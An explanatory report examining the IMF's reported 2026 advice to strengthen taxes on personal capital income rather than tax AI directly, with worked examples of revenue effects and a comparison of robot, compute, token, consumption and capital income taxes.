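# The IMF Proposal to Tax Personal Capital Income More Heavily as AI Erodes Taxes on Labor

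## What the IMF proposed and what counts as capital income

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and advises its member countries on economic policy, including taxation. In autumn 2026 it advised governments to strengthen the taxes that individuals pay on profits, interest and dividends, and advised against a special tax on artificial intelligence or robots. The aim is to protect government revenue, much of which comes from people's work through income tax and the social contributions that workers and employers pay. In Britain, income taxes bring in more than a quarter of all tax receipts, and National Insurance, the British social contribution, brings in about another 16 percent, according to City AM's *IMF boss issues warning on ‘tax erosion’ from AI* (2026). If AI takes over a good part of paid work, more of a country's income will go to people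 who own companies and other assets, and many tax systems tax dividends and share gains more lightly than wages.

The IMF can argue for tax changes in its regular reviews of each country's economy and attach conditions to its loans to governments, but it cannot levy or repeal taxes itself. Most finance ministries can treat its proposal as advice, and assessing that advice starts with who gave it and how it was worded.

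### The advice and its standing

The source for the recommendation is a news report, not an IMF document. *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* (Mann, 2026), published in The Rio Times on November 7, reported that the IMF proposes no AI tax but says tax systems must adapt because AI may shrink taxable income. The list of profits, interest and dividends is also a paraphrase. The underlying text's exact wording, authorship, date and official status within the IMF therefore remain uncertain.

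A publication's rank matters because not all IMF publications commit the IMF to a position. The Executive Board, whose directors represent the member countries, can take a position for the whole institution, but most of what the press attributes to "the IMF" is staff work. The Executive Directors discussed the *World Economic Outlook* (2026), the IMF's main October survey of the world economy, on September 28, yet the published version still carries a notice that its views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the directors or their governments. A staff discussion note commits the IMF even less, because its authors publish it to invite comment and are solely responsible for it. A news summary is therefore not enough to support a minister's claim to parliament that "the IMF" wants heavier taxes on dividends.

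The IMF (2026) presented the latest edition of the *Fiscal Monitor*, its half-yearly report on public finances, on October 14 during its annual meetings in Bangkok, warning of rising debt, higher interest rates and persistent spending pressure. The edition has a chapter on taxation. Two press accounts, Lawder's *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue* (2026) and El Economista's *FMI propone reformar sistemas tributarios* (2026), describe a program of cleaner value-added taxes, company taxes that discourage investment less, and stronger tax administration, promoted as a way to raise more revenue without higher tax rates. This program differs from a proposal to tax capital income more, and a ministry should not cite one as support for the other.

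The two can be reconciled, though, because "strengthen" need not mean "raise the rate". A government can also strengthen a tax on dividends by closing an exemption or by making banks report what they pay and to whom. It is unclear from the reported summary which of these measures the IMF has in mind, and the choice makes a large difference to a ministry.

The advice also depends on the possibility that AI will shrink taxable income. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, had raised that concern in the weeks before. On October 12, at the opening of the Bangkok meetings, she called AI "a slow-moving tsunami" and warned that it could tilt the economy toward capital and away from labor, as The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026) reported. Three days later, in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) argued that AI might add about half a percentage point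 a year to global growth over the next decade, but could also "reduce labor income, increase inequality, and erode the tax base" (the total income, spending or property to which a tax applies). Governments, already heavily in debt, would at the same time need money for infrastructure, training and the people worst hit.

Georgieva wrote only that these effects "could" happen, and in the same article she said that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". She asked governments to reexamine their medium-term budget plans with AI in mind, to prepare for a loss that she did not claim had begun. City AM took her to be suggesting a shift of revenue from labor toward land or investment, but the passage it quotes names no tax and mentions only "tax systems designed for the AI era" and "hard choices". Her October article describes the problem, and the advice that Mann reported in November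 comes closest to recommending a solution.

Georgieva's article makes one recommendation on tax design, which is that governments should calibrate their tax systems so that they do not excessively favor or impede automation. A robot tax, meaning a tax on automation itself, whether on robots, AI software, computing power or AI output, impedes automation by making it more expensive. A system that taxes wages heavily and lets companies write off machines and software generously favors automation, because it gives companies a financial reason to automate even where a person would do the job as cheaply. The word "excessively" implies that a tax system may favor or impede automation to some extent, but nobody at the IMF has said publicly how much.

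A tax on personal capital income fits this principle fairly well. A shareholder owes the same tax on a dividend whether the company earned the money with translators or with translation software. The tax takes no interest in how the company produces, so it gives the company no direct reason to prefer one over the other. (It may still affect how much people invest at all, which is a separate problem.)

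The IMF advises against taxing AI directly, even though the option was under discussion at its own events. At the Bangkok meetings, a session called "Rethinking Taxation for the AI Era" asked whether governments should levy special taxes on computing power, energy or AI subscriptions, according to the Thai news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026). In late 2025, the IMF had held a closed simulation in Washington with about 50 experts, including some from Google DeepMind, the Rand Corporation and the US Federal Reserve Board. InternetUA's *МВФ назвав несподівану загрозу штучного інтелекту для економіки* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists the remedies experts thought possible: higher taxes on wealth and luxury goods, higher consumption taxes, a revision of company taxation, and taxes on the use of AI or on computing power.

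Hebous and Klemm (2026) argue against that last item in a tax journal article, *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?*, saying that a tax aimed specifically at AI could be inefficient and that people would end up bearing it anyway.

### What IMF staff had already proposed in 2024

Both parts of the 2026 advice date back to at least June 2024. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI*, a staff discussion note by Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2024), looked at how taxes and public spending could steer the technology and spread its benefits. According to the Irish Examiner's *Balance effects of AI with profits tax and green levy, says IMF*, the note counseled against taxing investment in AI and suggested higher taxes on capital income, through both corporation tax and personal income tax on interest, dividends and capital gains. It also floated a tax on excess profits and a green levy to offset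 AI's carbon emissions.

The reasoning was familiar too. The note raised the concern that gains from AI would widen the wealth gap, The National (2024) reported. It also argued that governments could now tax capital income more effectively because tax authorities automatically exchange information about accounts. *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of Artificial Intelligence to Humanity* (2024), IPS's copy of the article that accompanied the note, already connected taxing capital income with labor's falling share of income. It urged an "agile approach" to prepare governments for highly disruptive scenarios. Ruud de Mooij, a co-author, presented the tax ideas only as options for countries to explore.

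By 2026, the IMF's position had changed mostly in prominence and focus. The managing director's own article at the annual meetings raised the concern about the tax base that had earlier appeared in a staff paper. In between, in April, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) drew lessons from a scenario-planning exercise. Era Dabla-Norris, who had also co-written the 2024 note, guided the work. The reported advice of 2026 is about what individuals receive and no longer covers excess profits, the green levy or corporation tax.

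Capital gains are not named either. The summary may include them under "profits", since people do speak of the profit on a sale of shares. But whether they are included matters to a ministry, as a single company's accounts will show.

### One company's money and the people who receive it

A hypothetical translation company sells $10 million of translations a year. It spends $6 million on staff, including employer social contributions, and $2 million on office space, software and other supplies. It also pays $0.4 million in interest to private individuals who have lent it money. That leaves a profit of $1.6 million, on which it pays 25 percent company tax, or $0.4 million. Of the remaining $1.2 million, it pays shareholders a dividend of $0.7 million and keeps $0.5 million. During the year, the market value of its shares rises from $20 million to $21 million.

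The $6 million is **labor income**, which consists of wages, salaries, employer contributions and, in other businesses, the part of self-employment income that pays for work. The Windfall Trust, a group that campaigns on the economics of advanced AI, notes in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* that taxes on labor income are hard to avoid because employers report wages automatically and the law allows few deductions.

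**Personal capital income** is what individuals receive from owning assets: dividends, interest, business profits, rent and capital gains. Here the lenders receive $0.4 million in interest, and the shareholders receive $0.7 million in dividends and a $1 million rise in their shares' value. The company's own profit of $1.6 million is company income, which becomes personal only when the company pays it out or when it raises the price at which an owner can sell. Adding the company's retained profit to the shareholders' gain would count some of the same money twice.

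"Individuals' profits", in the IMF's reported list, therefore most naturally means the profits of people who run unincorporated businesses. If the translation business were a partnership, its profit would appear on the partners' own tax returns, and part of it would be labor income, because it would be pay for their translating. Owners of small companies also mix labor and capital income when they pay themselves a low salary and a high dividend, since part of the dividend is then pay for their work.

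The share gain is the largest of the three items, at $1 million of the $2.1 million that lenders and shareholders gained in the year. Most countries tax it only on realization, when an owner sells. The **effective tax rate** is the tax that someone actually pays, after exemptions, deductions and delays, divided by the income it falls on. Suppose the law taxes both dividends and gains at 20 percent. The shareholders pay $0.14 million on their dividend and, for now, nothing on the rise in their shares, so their effective rate on the $1.7 million they gained is about 8 percent. If a government strengthened its dividend tax and left gains alone, it would tax only the smaller part of their income more heavily, and they would have a reason to take less of it as dividends.

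Now the company buys an AI system from a foreign supplier for $0.8 million a year and cuts its staff costs by a third. Its sales do not change.

| $ million a year | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Supplies from other businesses | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Wages and employer contributions | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Interest to lenders | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Profit before tax | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Company tax at 25 percent | 0.4 | 0.7 |
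| Dividend | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Profit the company keeps | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The **labor share** is the fraction of national income that goes to labor. For a single company, the nearest equivalent is staff costs divided by value added, which is sales minus supplies. With AI, this share falls from 75 percent (6 out of 8) to about 56 percent (4 out of 7.2).

Suppose taxes and contributions on labor come to 40 percent of staff costs, and the dismissed translators find no other work. The government loses $0.8 million in tax on labor and gains $0.3 million in company tax. The shareholders owe nothing more this year because the company kept the extra profit and left its dividend unchanged, so the government is $0.5 million short. If the company had paid out the extra $0.9 million instead, the 20 percent dividend tax would have brought in another $0.18 million and cut the shortfall to $0.32 million.

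The remaining $0.32 million gap is 40 percent of the $0.8 million that now goes to the foreign AI supplier. The shift from wages to dividends loses the government no revenue, because at these rates distributed profit is taxed as heavily as labor. The company pays 25 percent and shareholders pay 20 percent of the remaining 75, for a total of 40 percent. The revenue problem in this example therefore has two causes, profit that owners have not yet taken out and income that has left the country, and a higher tax on dividends does not directly address either. Real tax systems seldom tax dividends and wages equally. Where dividends are taxed less in total, a third gap opens, and this is the gap that a higher dividend rate can close. Such a gap arises easily with interest. The company deducts interest before calculating its taxable profit, so the lenders' $0.4 million is taxed only at their own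 20 percent, half the total rate on dividends.

A tax on profit affects investment differently depending on which part of the profit it falls on. The **normal return** is what investors need, given the risk, to make an investment at all. If the owners put $10 million into the translation company and would have invested elsewhere for less than 8 percent a year, their normal return is $0.8 million a year. A tax that reduces this return may discourage people from starting similar companies. Any profit above the normal return is **economic rent**, which might come from market power or from owning something scarce. The company had $0.8 million of rent before AI and has $2 million with it. In principle, a government can tax rent heavily without discouraging the investment, because the investment would still be worth making. Hebous and Klemm want governments to target the rents of the digital era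 for this reason.

However, a dividend does not show how much of it is rent, and an ordinary dividend tax falls on both the rent and the rest. The company may not keep the rent either. If rivals buy the same AI system and cut their prices, customers will get the benefit, or the supplier will take it by raising its fee. According to Bangkokbiznews, Adrian Brown, who runs the Windfall Trust, told the Bangkok session that even cheap or free AI services pose a tax problem because they reduce taxable spending.

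The last distinction is between source-based and residence-based taxes. A **source-based tax** falls on income that arises in a country, whoever owns it. The 25 percent company tax is source-based, because the translation company owes it at home even if all its shareholders live abroad. A **residence-based tax** falls on people who live in a country, wherever their income arises. Taxes on personal capital income are mostly residence-based. A resident who owns shares in the foreign AI supplier owes tax at home on the supplier's dividends. A foreigner who owns shares in the translation company generally pays income tax on its dividends in her own country, though the company's home country may withhold some tax before the money leaves.

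The IMF's advice would help some governments more than others. It suits a country whose residents own much of the world's AI industry, directly or through funds. A country that buys AI from abroad and whose citizens hold few shares has less capital income to tax, because its wages shrink while the profits go to shareholders who are taxed elsewhere. InternetUA reports that the IMF sees the greatest risk in countries that mostly use AI rather than develop it, which is nearly every country except the United States and China.

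## Estimating how much tax on labor is at risk

A finance ministry that takes the IMF's warning seriously will want to estimate how much of its country's labor tax revenue is at risk. The most widely cited figure is the share of revenue that comes from labor, but it is less informative than it seems, and published estimates of it differ.

### What counts as a tax on labor

Estimates of the share of US federal revenue that comes from taxes on labor range from about two-thirds to 84 percent. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, puts the share at 84 percent in 2024. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts it at about three-quarters, based on a Congressional report with 2023 data. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a November 2026 RAND brief by Wenger and two colleagues, puts it at about two-thirds.

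Most of the disagreement must come from the individual income tax. Payroll taxes, the American form of social contributions, fall almost entirely on pay, but the individual income tax also covers dividends, interest, rent, capital gains and the profits of unincorporated businesses. It makes up about 49 percent of federal revenue, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* (2026). Price and Suresh count all of it as a tax on labor, add payroll taxes, and get 84 percent. An estimate of three-quarters requires counting nearly a fifth of the individual income tax as a tax on capital, and an estimate of two-thirds requires counting more than a third.

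The lower figures suit a ministry's purpose better. When income shifts from wages to dividends, income tax receipts from dividends rise, so a ministry that classifies those receipts as labor tax would wrongly count them as revenue at risk.

A ministry can make the split from its own tax returns, but it has to make some judgment calls. Suppose a lawyer earns a salary of $150,000 and collects $50,000 in rent, and tax rates rise with income. If the ministry stacks the rent on top of the salary, the lawyer's highest rates apply to the rent, and the tax on capital looks high. If it spreads the tax evenly over all $200,000, the tax on capital looks lower. Owner-managers raise a similar problem, since part of their profit is really pay for their work.

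*Reforming the Fiscal Architecture for an Automated World* (The Epoch Times, 2026) puts labor's share of revenue at roughly 50 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This figure is secondhand and useful only as an order of magnitude. It is consistent with Britain, where income tax and National Insurance together make up a little over 40 percent of receipts, according to City AM. One reason for the gap with the United States, according to Brookings, is that many other advanced countries raise a lot from value-added tax, which the US federal government doesn't have. The American percentages also leave out the states, which rely more on sales taxes.

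Even a country with a large value-added tax loses some of the revenue from it when wages disappear, because most households pay for what they buy out of their wages.

### What a shift in income costs

The share of revenue from labor cannot tell a ministry how much it would lose if income moved from workers to owners, because it leaves out what the owners would pay. A simple formula includes both:

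revenue = (labor tax rate × labor income) + (capital tax rate × capital income)

A hypothetical country has a national income of 100, of which 60 goes to labor and 40 to capital. Its effective tax rates, after exemptions and delays, are 30 percent on labor income and 15 percent on capital income, so its revenue is 18 plus 6, or 24. If labor's share falls to 50 and capital's rises to 50, revenue falls to 15 plus 7.5, or 22.5.

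| | Labor income | Capital income | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Labor's part falls to 50 | 50 | 50 | 22.5 |
| The same, with an 18 percent rate on capital | 50 | 50 | 24 |
| The same split and old rates, with 6.7 percent growth | 53.3 | 53.3 | 24 |
| The same split and old rates, with 20 percent growth | 60 | 60 | 27 |

The loss equals the income that moves multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates. Here that is 10 × (30 − 15) percent, or 1.5. A government that taxed both kinds of income at 24 percent would also start with revenue of 24, most of it from labor, but would lose nothing from the shift. A ministry should therefore measure the gap between its tax rates before considering labor's share of revenue.

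"AI may shrink labor income" can mean that labor's share of income falls or that total wages fall. The last row of the table shows the first happening without the second. Labor's share has dropped from 60 to 50 percent, but the economy has grown enough that workers still earn 60 in total, and the government has 3 more than it started with. If neither total wages nor capital income falls, a lower labor share cannot reduce revenue in money terms at unchanged tax rates.

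Revenue can still fall relative to national income. In that last row the government collects 27 out of 120, or 22.5 percent, down from 24 percent. If public salaries, pensions and health costs grow in line with the economy, the government needs 28.8 and is 1.8 short. So growth prevents a shortfall only if spending grows more slowly than income.

The most detailed American estimate depends heavily on this condition. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) start from the Congressional Budget Office's 30-year projections, in which federal debt rises from 101 to 175 percent of GDP. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth and everyone's income rises in proportion, they estimate that debt ends up 39 percentage points lower. But 30 of those points come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP,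 and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. They warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has in the past let most spending outside the biggest benefit programs grow roughly as fast as GDP.

They also modeled a scenario close to the one the IMF fears, in which AI adds a percentage point to productivity growth, permanently displaces 6 percent of workers, and sends all the extra income to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Debt still ends up 49 points lower than in the official projection. It would have ended up 94 points lower if the same households had received the extra income partly as wages. For the United States, the shift to capital would cost the government about half of a large fiscal gain but would not leave the budget worse off than projected, at least if the growth arrives.

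The result depends heavily on the tax rate on capital, which Dynan and colleagues had to estimate. They put the tax on new investment that earns only a normal return at about 10 percent. For income from existing assets and for economic rent, they combined the 21 percent company tax with an assumed 9 percent tax on shareholders' gains, for a total rate of 28 percent. They assumed that capital income was split evenly between these two categories, which gave an average of 19 percent, and lowered that to 15 percent to allow for evasion. The comparable rate for the richest fifth of households on all their income is 25.9 percent.

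By their own numbers, the tax on rents is already slightly heavier than the average tax on well-off households. A ministry would expect a small loss if it thinks AI profits will be mostly rent and go to owners it can tax, but a much larger loss if it thinks they will come mainly from new equipment with generous write-offs. In the example above, a capital rate of 28 percent cuts the loss from 1.5 to 0.2, and a rate of 10 percent raises it to 2, though both rates also change the revenue the country starts with. It makes sense to run the estimate with both rates, because nobody yet knows which kind of profit will dominate.

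The average tax rate on labor may understate the lost revenue. Wenger and his co-authors expect the workers hit hardest by AI to be highly paid ones, such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals, who pay more than the average rate. If the 10 that labor loses had been taxed at 40 percent instead of 30, revenue would drop to 21.5, and the government would need a 20 percent rate on capital to get back to 24.

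### RAND's four scenarios

In RAND's work, unlike in the simple example, the lost wages may not turn into profit at all. Wenger's brief estimates that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of all the hours Americans work. The effect on federal revenue depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices. Those two questions produce four scenarios, and RAND estimated income taxes, payroll taxes and corporate receipts for each. Price and Suresh, who set out the framework in an August report, applied it to a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labor and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce.

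The example country illustrates how the scenarios differ. The figures below, which are not RAND's, apply the rates of 30 and 15 percent to a case in which AI takes over work that used to pay 10.

| Displaced workers | AI prices | Labor income | Capital income | Revenue (24 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find equally paid jobs | Monopoly | 60 | 50 | 25.5 |
| Find equally paid jobs | At cost | 60 | 40 | 24 |
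| Find no jobs | Monopoly | 50 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Find no jobs | At cost | 50 | 40 | 21 |

The table shows the end point of each scenario but not the transition to it. Price and Suresh conclude that even if displaced workers look for and find jobs at similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession.

If companies charge monopoly prices and no new jobs appear, most of the lost wages become company profit. Price and Suresh calculate that the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double, from today's 21 percent to somewhere above 40, to match what the government collects on labor. This comparison leaves out the taxes shareholders pay on top of the company tax. Including them narrows the gap, as the 28 percent figure from Dynan and colleagues suggests. The IMF's advice would strengthen these shareholder taxes, whereas Price and Suresh recommend shifting toward corporate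 and excise taxes and stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries.

The bottom row is the hardest case for the IMF's proposal. If anyone can run a capable AI system for little more than the cost of the computing, companies that use AI will undercut those that employ people, but competition will keep their own margins close to zero. Customers will gain from lower prices, but there will be little new profit for a government to tax. To restore its revenue to 24, the example country would need to tax capital income at 22.5 percent, even though that income had not grown. Falling prices would make some of what the government buys cheaper, but its debts would stay the same in money terms while its revenue shrank.

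A country can end up in nearly the same position without any fall in prices if its AI profits go abroad. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a modeling study of the European Union, considers the case where foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds. The income they take home escapes both the consumption tax and a residence-based tax on capital.

The same study found that the money governments save by automating their own work usually does not make up for the lost tax. In the main scenario, where public services expand with demand, more public-sector automation lowers the labor share, and the lost tax exceeds the savings in all but two member states. The real pressure on budgets would probably be greater, because the model assumes full employment and so leaves out unemployment benefits and the income tax that jobless people stop paying.

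### What the IMF learned from its scenario exercise

In December 2025, the IMF ran a closed simulation to find out which policies would hold up if AI advanced much faster than economic forecasters expect. It produced no revenue estimate. The IMF developed the scenarios with the Windfall Trust. Barhoumi and colleagues report about 50 participants, of whom about 15 were outside experts and about 30 were IMF staff.

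Participants split into six groups, each taking one scenario and a set of topics such as growth, employment or government budgets. In the "Status Quo" session, they worked out what would happen if no government changed its policies. In the "Governments Respond" session, they discussed what governments would probably do, or ought to do.

Both scenarios assume the timelines of the heads of leading AI companies, in which AI reaches the level of human experts within five years and can do most mental and physical work by the early 2030s. They differ in how quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI. Under "baseline diffusion", regulation, public hostility, job protection and infrastructure shortages slow adoption. Under "runaway diffusion", companies adopt AI almost without restraint, some operate with few or no employees, and many people who still have paid work are no longer strictly needed.

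Both scenarios assumed extraordinary technical progress, so the exercise shows what might follow if the technology gets that far, not that labor taxes will erode. In that case, participants expected income tax receipts to weaken, especially under runaway diffusion, even after allowing for higher pay among people who keep their jobs. They thought higher company taxes would make up only part of the loss, because capital can move and countries compete to attract it. Spending would also rise. Unemployment insurance and other benefits that depend on a work record would reach fewer of the people in need, so governments would have to pay for support in some other way.

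From this, Barhoumi and colleagues concluded that governments should avoid "blunt 'robot taxes'" and strengthen the taxation of personal capital income, with better enforcement and safeguards against erosion of the tax base. They consider this important whether AI spreads slowly or quickly. Their recommendation closely resembles the advice that the press reported in November 2026. Like other staff work, their note does not commit the IMF, but ministries can read it directly instead of relying on a newspaper summary.

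In the baseline scenario, investors decide in 2027 that the returns on AI are disappointing, and companies that borrowed heavily to build data centers get into trouble. A government that had come to depend more on taxes on dividends and share gains would then collect less from them than planned, while wages would still be under pressure.

### What the data show so far

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of U.S. gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, published by the International Business Times in December 2026. That year is on track to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

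A ministry has to follow one measure of the labor share over time. The 49.6 percent figure covers only employee pay, while estimates of about 60 percent generally also include what the self-employed earn by working. Putting 49.6 into the formula after starting from 60 would mistake this difference in definition for a fall in labor's share.

Total pay can also rise while employees' share of the economy is at a record low. If employees receive 50 percent of an economy that grows by 5 percent in a year, before adjusting for inflation, their share would have to drop below about 47.6 percent that year for their total pay to fall. Income tax and payroll tax receipts depend on total pay, and the share would have to fall very fast to reduce it.

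There is little sign of mass displacement in the job market. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 (*November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, HRD America, December 2026). In a labor force of roughly 170 million, a change of 6,000 is negligible. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 0.12 percent of the labor force (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December 2026). The bank also estimates that data centers have lifted construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. Companies' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence in either direction, but the true total would have to be about 80 times higher to reach RAND's 10 percent.

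The IMF reads the evidence in much the same way. Georgieva wrote in October that no effect on the job market was apparent yet. A month earlier, *The Impact of AI and Future-Proofing the Economy* (2026), an IMF note for a meeting of EU finance ministers in Dublin, described the net effect on jobs as uncertain. About 60 percent of workers in Europe's advanced economies work in occupations that AI could strongly affect, but in about half of those jobs it may make the worker more productive instead of redundant. A ministry that multiplied its labor tax receipts by 60 percent would get a large but nearly meaningless estimate of the revenue at risk.

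The Dublin note's productivity estimate suggests that governments may not be able to grow out of the problem. It puts AI's contribution to European productivity at around 1 percent in total over five years. If national income rose by the same 1 percent, the example country could absorb a fall in the labor share of only about 1.6 points before revenue dropped. At that pace, AI alone would take far longer than five years to produce growth of 6.7 percent.

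It is unclear whether AI has lowered the American labor share at all. The share was falling long before companies began using chatbots, and economists have blamed import competition, weaker unions and the market power of large firms. Dynan and colleagues cite research on the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports that eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The AI boom may also lower the share without replacing any workers. If chipmakers and data center owners earn exceptional profits, capital income and government revenue rise, and labor's share of total income falls even though every worker keeps the same job at the same pay.

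ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, takes the opposing view that any AI effect will be temporary. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labor's share fell dramatically and persistently, which it considers highly unlikely because displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technology. It advises against changing the tax base on the assumption that labor income will decline. The example country's figures support ITIF's claim that the fall would have to be large, since a one-point drop in labor's share would reduce revenue by only 0.15 points, or about 0.6 percent of the total.

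The historical record is more reassuring about tax revenue than about workers. Dynan and colleagues describe how American telephone operators replaced by mechanical switches tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later. In the places that Chinese imports hit hardest, employment generally recovered, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labor market. Payroll tax receipts don't depend on who holds the jobs, but spending on benefits does, as does the welfare of the displaced workers.

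It is also impossible to tell from history whether new work will appear quickly enough this time. In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share dips while automation spreads, then recovers to a level that depends on how many new tasks emerge for people. ITIF in effect assumes there will be plenty. That assumption fails if AI can learn the new tasks as fast as people can, which no earlier technology could do.

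*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, shows a wide range of possible outcomes even for the next few years. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, too little to detect in the monthly statistics. In its extreme scenario, labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job, while the economy grows by 15 percent a year. At the example country's tax rates, that fall in labor's share would cut revenue from 24 to 21.75 percent of national income, but less than a year of growth would restore the amount of money collected. The government would then collect more than before, even with millions of people looking for work. Its main problems would be the cost of supporting them and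 the lower ratio of revenue to national income.

An unemployment rate of 4.0 percent is consistent with both the modest scenario and the early stage of a much worse one. Barhoumi and colleagues therefore want governments to track AI adoption, and the jobs it affects, in near real time. A ministry's own payroll records may be the best place to start, because employers report wages and withhold tax every month or so, long before statisticians publish a reliable labor share. If Price and Suresh are right that losing highly paid office jobs would reduce revenue the most, a drop in the tax withheld from the top tenth of earners should be an early sign of those losses.

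## Choosing what to tax if wages shrink

A finance ministry that expects to lose a lot of labor tax revenue can try to replace it by taxing automation, computing hardware, AI output, household spending or personal capital income. Lawmakers and campaigners have proposed versions of all five. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American local, state and federal governments, from a fee on data centers' water to a value-added tax.

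| Tax base | Who hands over the money | What the tax discourages | What an inspector has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI software | Companies that automate | Replacing workers with machines | Work that people would otherwise have done |
| Computing power and chips | Data center owners, chip importers | Building data centers and training models | Chips, electricity or computing operations |
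| AI output (token tax) | AI suppliers or their customers | Using AI, for good purposes or bad | The amount of output, or the bill for it |
| Consumption | Shops and other sellers | Working for pay, and buying what people could make or do at home | Sales, minus purchases under a value-added tax |
| Personal capital income | Shareholders, lenders, landlords, business owners | Saving, investing and selling assets | Dividends, interest, rent, profits and gains |

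Most countries already tax the bases at the bottom of the table and have the forms, case law and trained staff to do it. For a tax on automation, they would have to create all of that from scratch, starting with a definition of automation.

### Ten clerks and an AI service

A hypothetical insurance broker employs ten clerks, at $50,000 a year each, to read claims and enter them in a database. The broker dismisses them, saving $500,000 a year in wages, and pays an AI company $150,000 a year to do the same work. A robot tax would be easy to apply in this case because the broker has records of both the ten dismissals and the new AI contract.

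Small changes to this example make it hard to decide what to tax. The broker might wait for the clerks to retire instead of dismissing them. It might send the claims to an outside firm that uses AI, without buying any AI itself. The AI might arrive in a free upgrade to software the broker already rents. The broker might also keep all ten clerks and process three times as many claims. A rival might use AI from its first day in business and never replace anyone. If the tax covers only dismissals, it would favor the rival over the broker, even though both do the same work with the same technology.

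To treat all these companies alike, the inspector would have to estimate how many clerks each would have employed without AI, a number that no company's books contain. Xavier Oberson, one of the first academics to propose a robot tax, drew on a Swiss tax that homeowners pay on the rental value of their own homes, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. The equivalent for automation is an imputed wage, so the broker would pay tax as if the AI service earned what the clerks used to earn. That could work in the first year, but the $500,000 would be arbitrary ten years later, when claims arrive in a form that no clerk ever handled.

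Economists get around the problem in their models by defining robots by their effects. Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, count as a robot any input that substitutes for routine workers and complements non-routine ones. A modeler can assume which inputs do this, but a tax inspector would need a labor market study for every software license. Marwala (2018), in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, concluded that robots are difficult to define and that taxing them amounts to raising corporate tax. The two taxes differ in that an automated company making a loss would still owe a robot tax, but a government that cannot identify robots will probably end up taxing profits instead.

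Ramzanali's list includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Both rely on counting people, which is easier than counting robots. A layoff tax would also fall on a broker that laid off clerks because it had lost customers, and it would make employers more cautious about hiring.

Governments have mostly avoided taxing robots. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that South Korea reduced its incentives for companies to deploy robots, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not enact one. Reducing an existing tax break is much simpler than creating a tax, because companies claim the break themselves and have to show that their equipment qualifies.

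### Chips and tokens

A tax on chips, electricity or computing operations could be applied to data centers, which are easy to find because they are big, expensive and connected to the power grid. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) traces the idea to 2017, when Bill Gates proposed taxing robots to replace the revenue lost with workers' jobs, and argues that a compute tax would do substantial economic damage. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, add that a tax on the computing used to train models discourages the training that improves them, and that its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

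Location is the bigger obstacle for most finance ministries, because the AI service that replaced the ten clerks may run in a data center on another continent. A country that uses AI but hosts little of it would collect almost nothing from a tax on local computing, and a duty on imported chips would not apply to a service delivered over the internet.

In the United States, where many of the data centers are, Senator Ron Wyden has proposed taxing them through an excise tax and ending some of their tax benefits, including immediate expensing, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment in the year it is made. Experts who reviewed such proposals repeatedly raised neutrality, meaning equal treatment of different investments, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. By that standard, ending immediate expensing for every industry removes a subsidy for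 machines in general, while ending it only for data centers effectively taxes AI, because a server then costs more after tax than a truck of the same price.

A token tax is a tax on the use of AI models. Tokens are the fragments of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and many AI companies bill by the token. According to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* excerpt, Gates has suggested taxing tokens, and Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill to do so. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case in *Position*, where they propose a surcharge at the point of sale each time a customer uses a model. They see two advantages over a robot tax: governments could enforce it with tools already developed for monitoring large-scale computing, and the revenue would go to the country where people use the AI instead of the one that hosts it.

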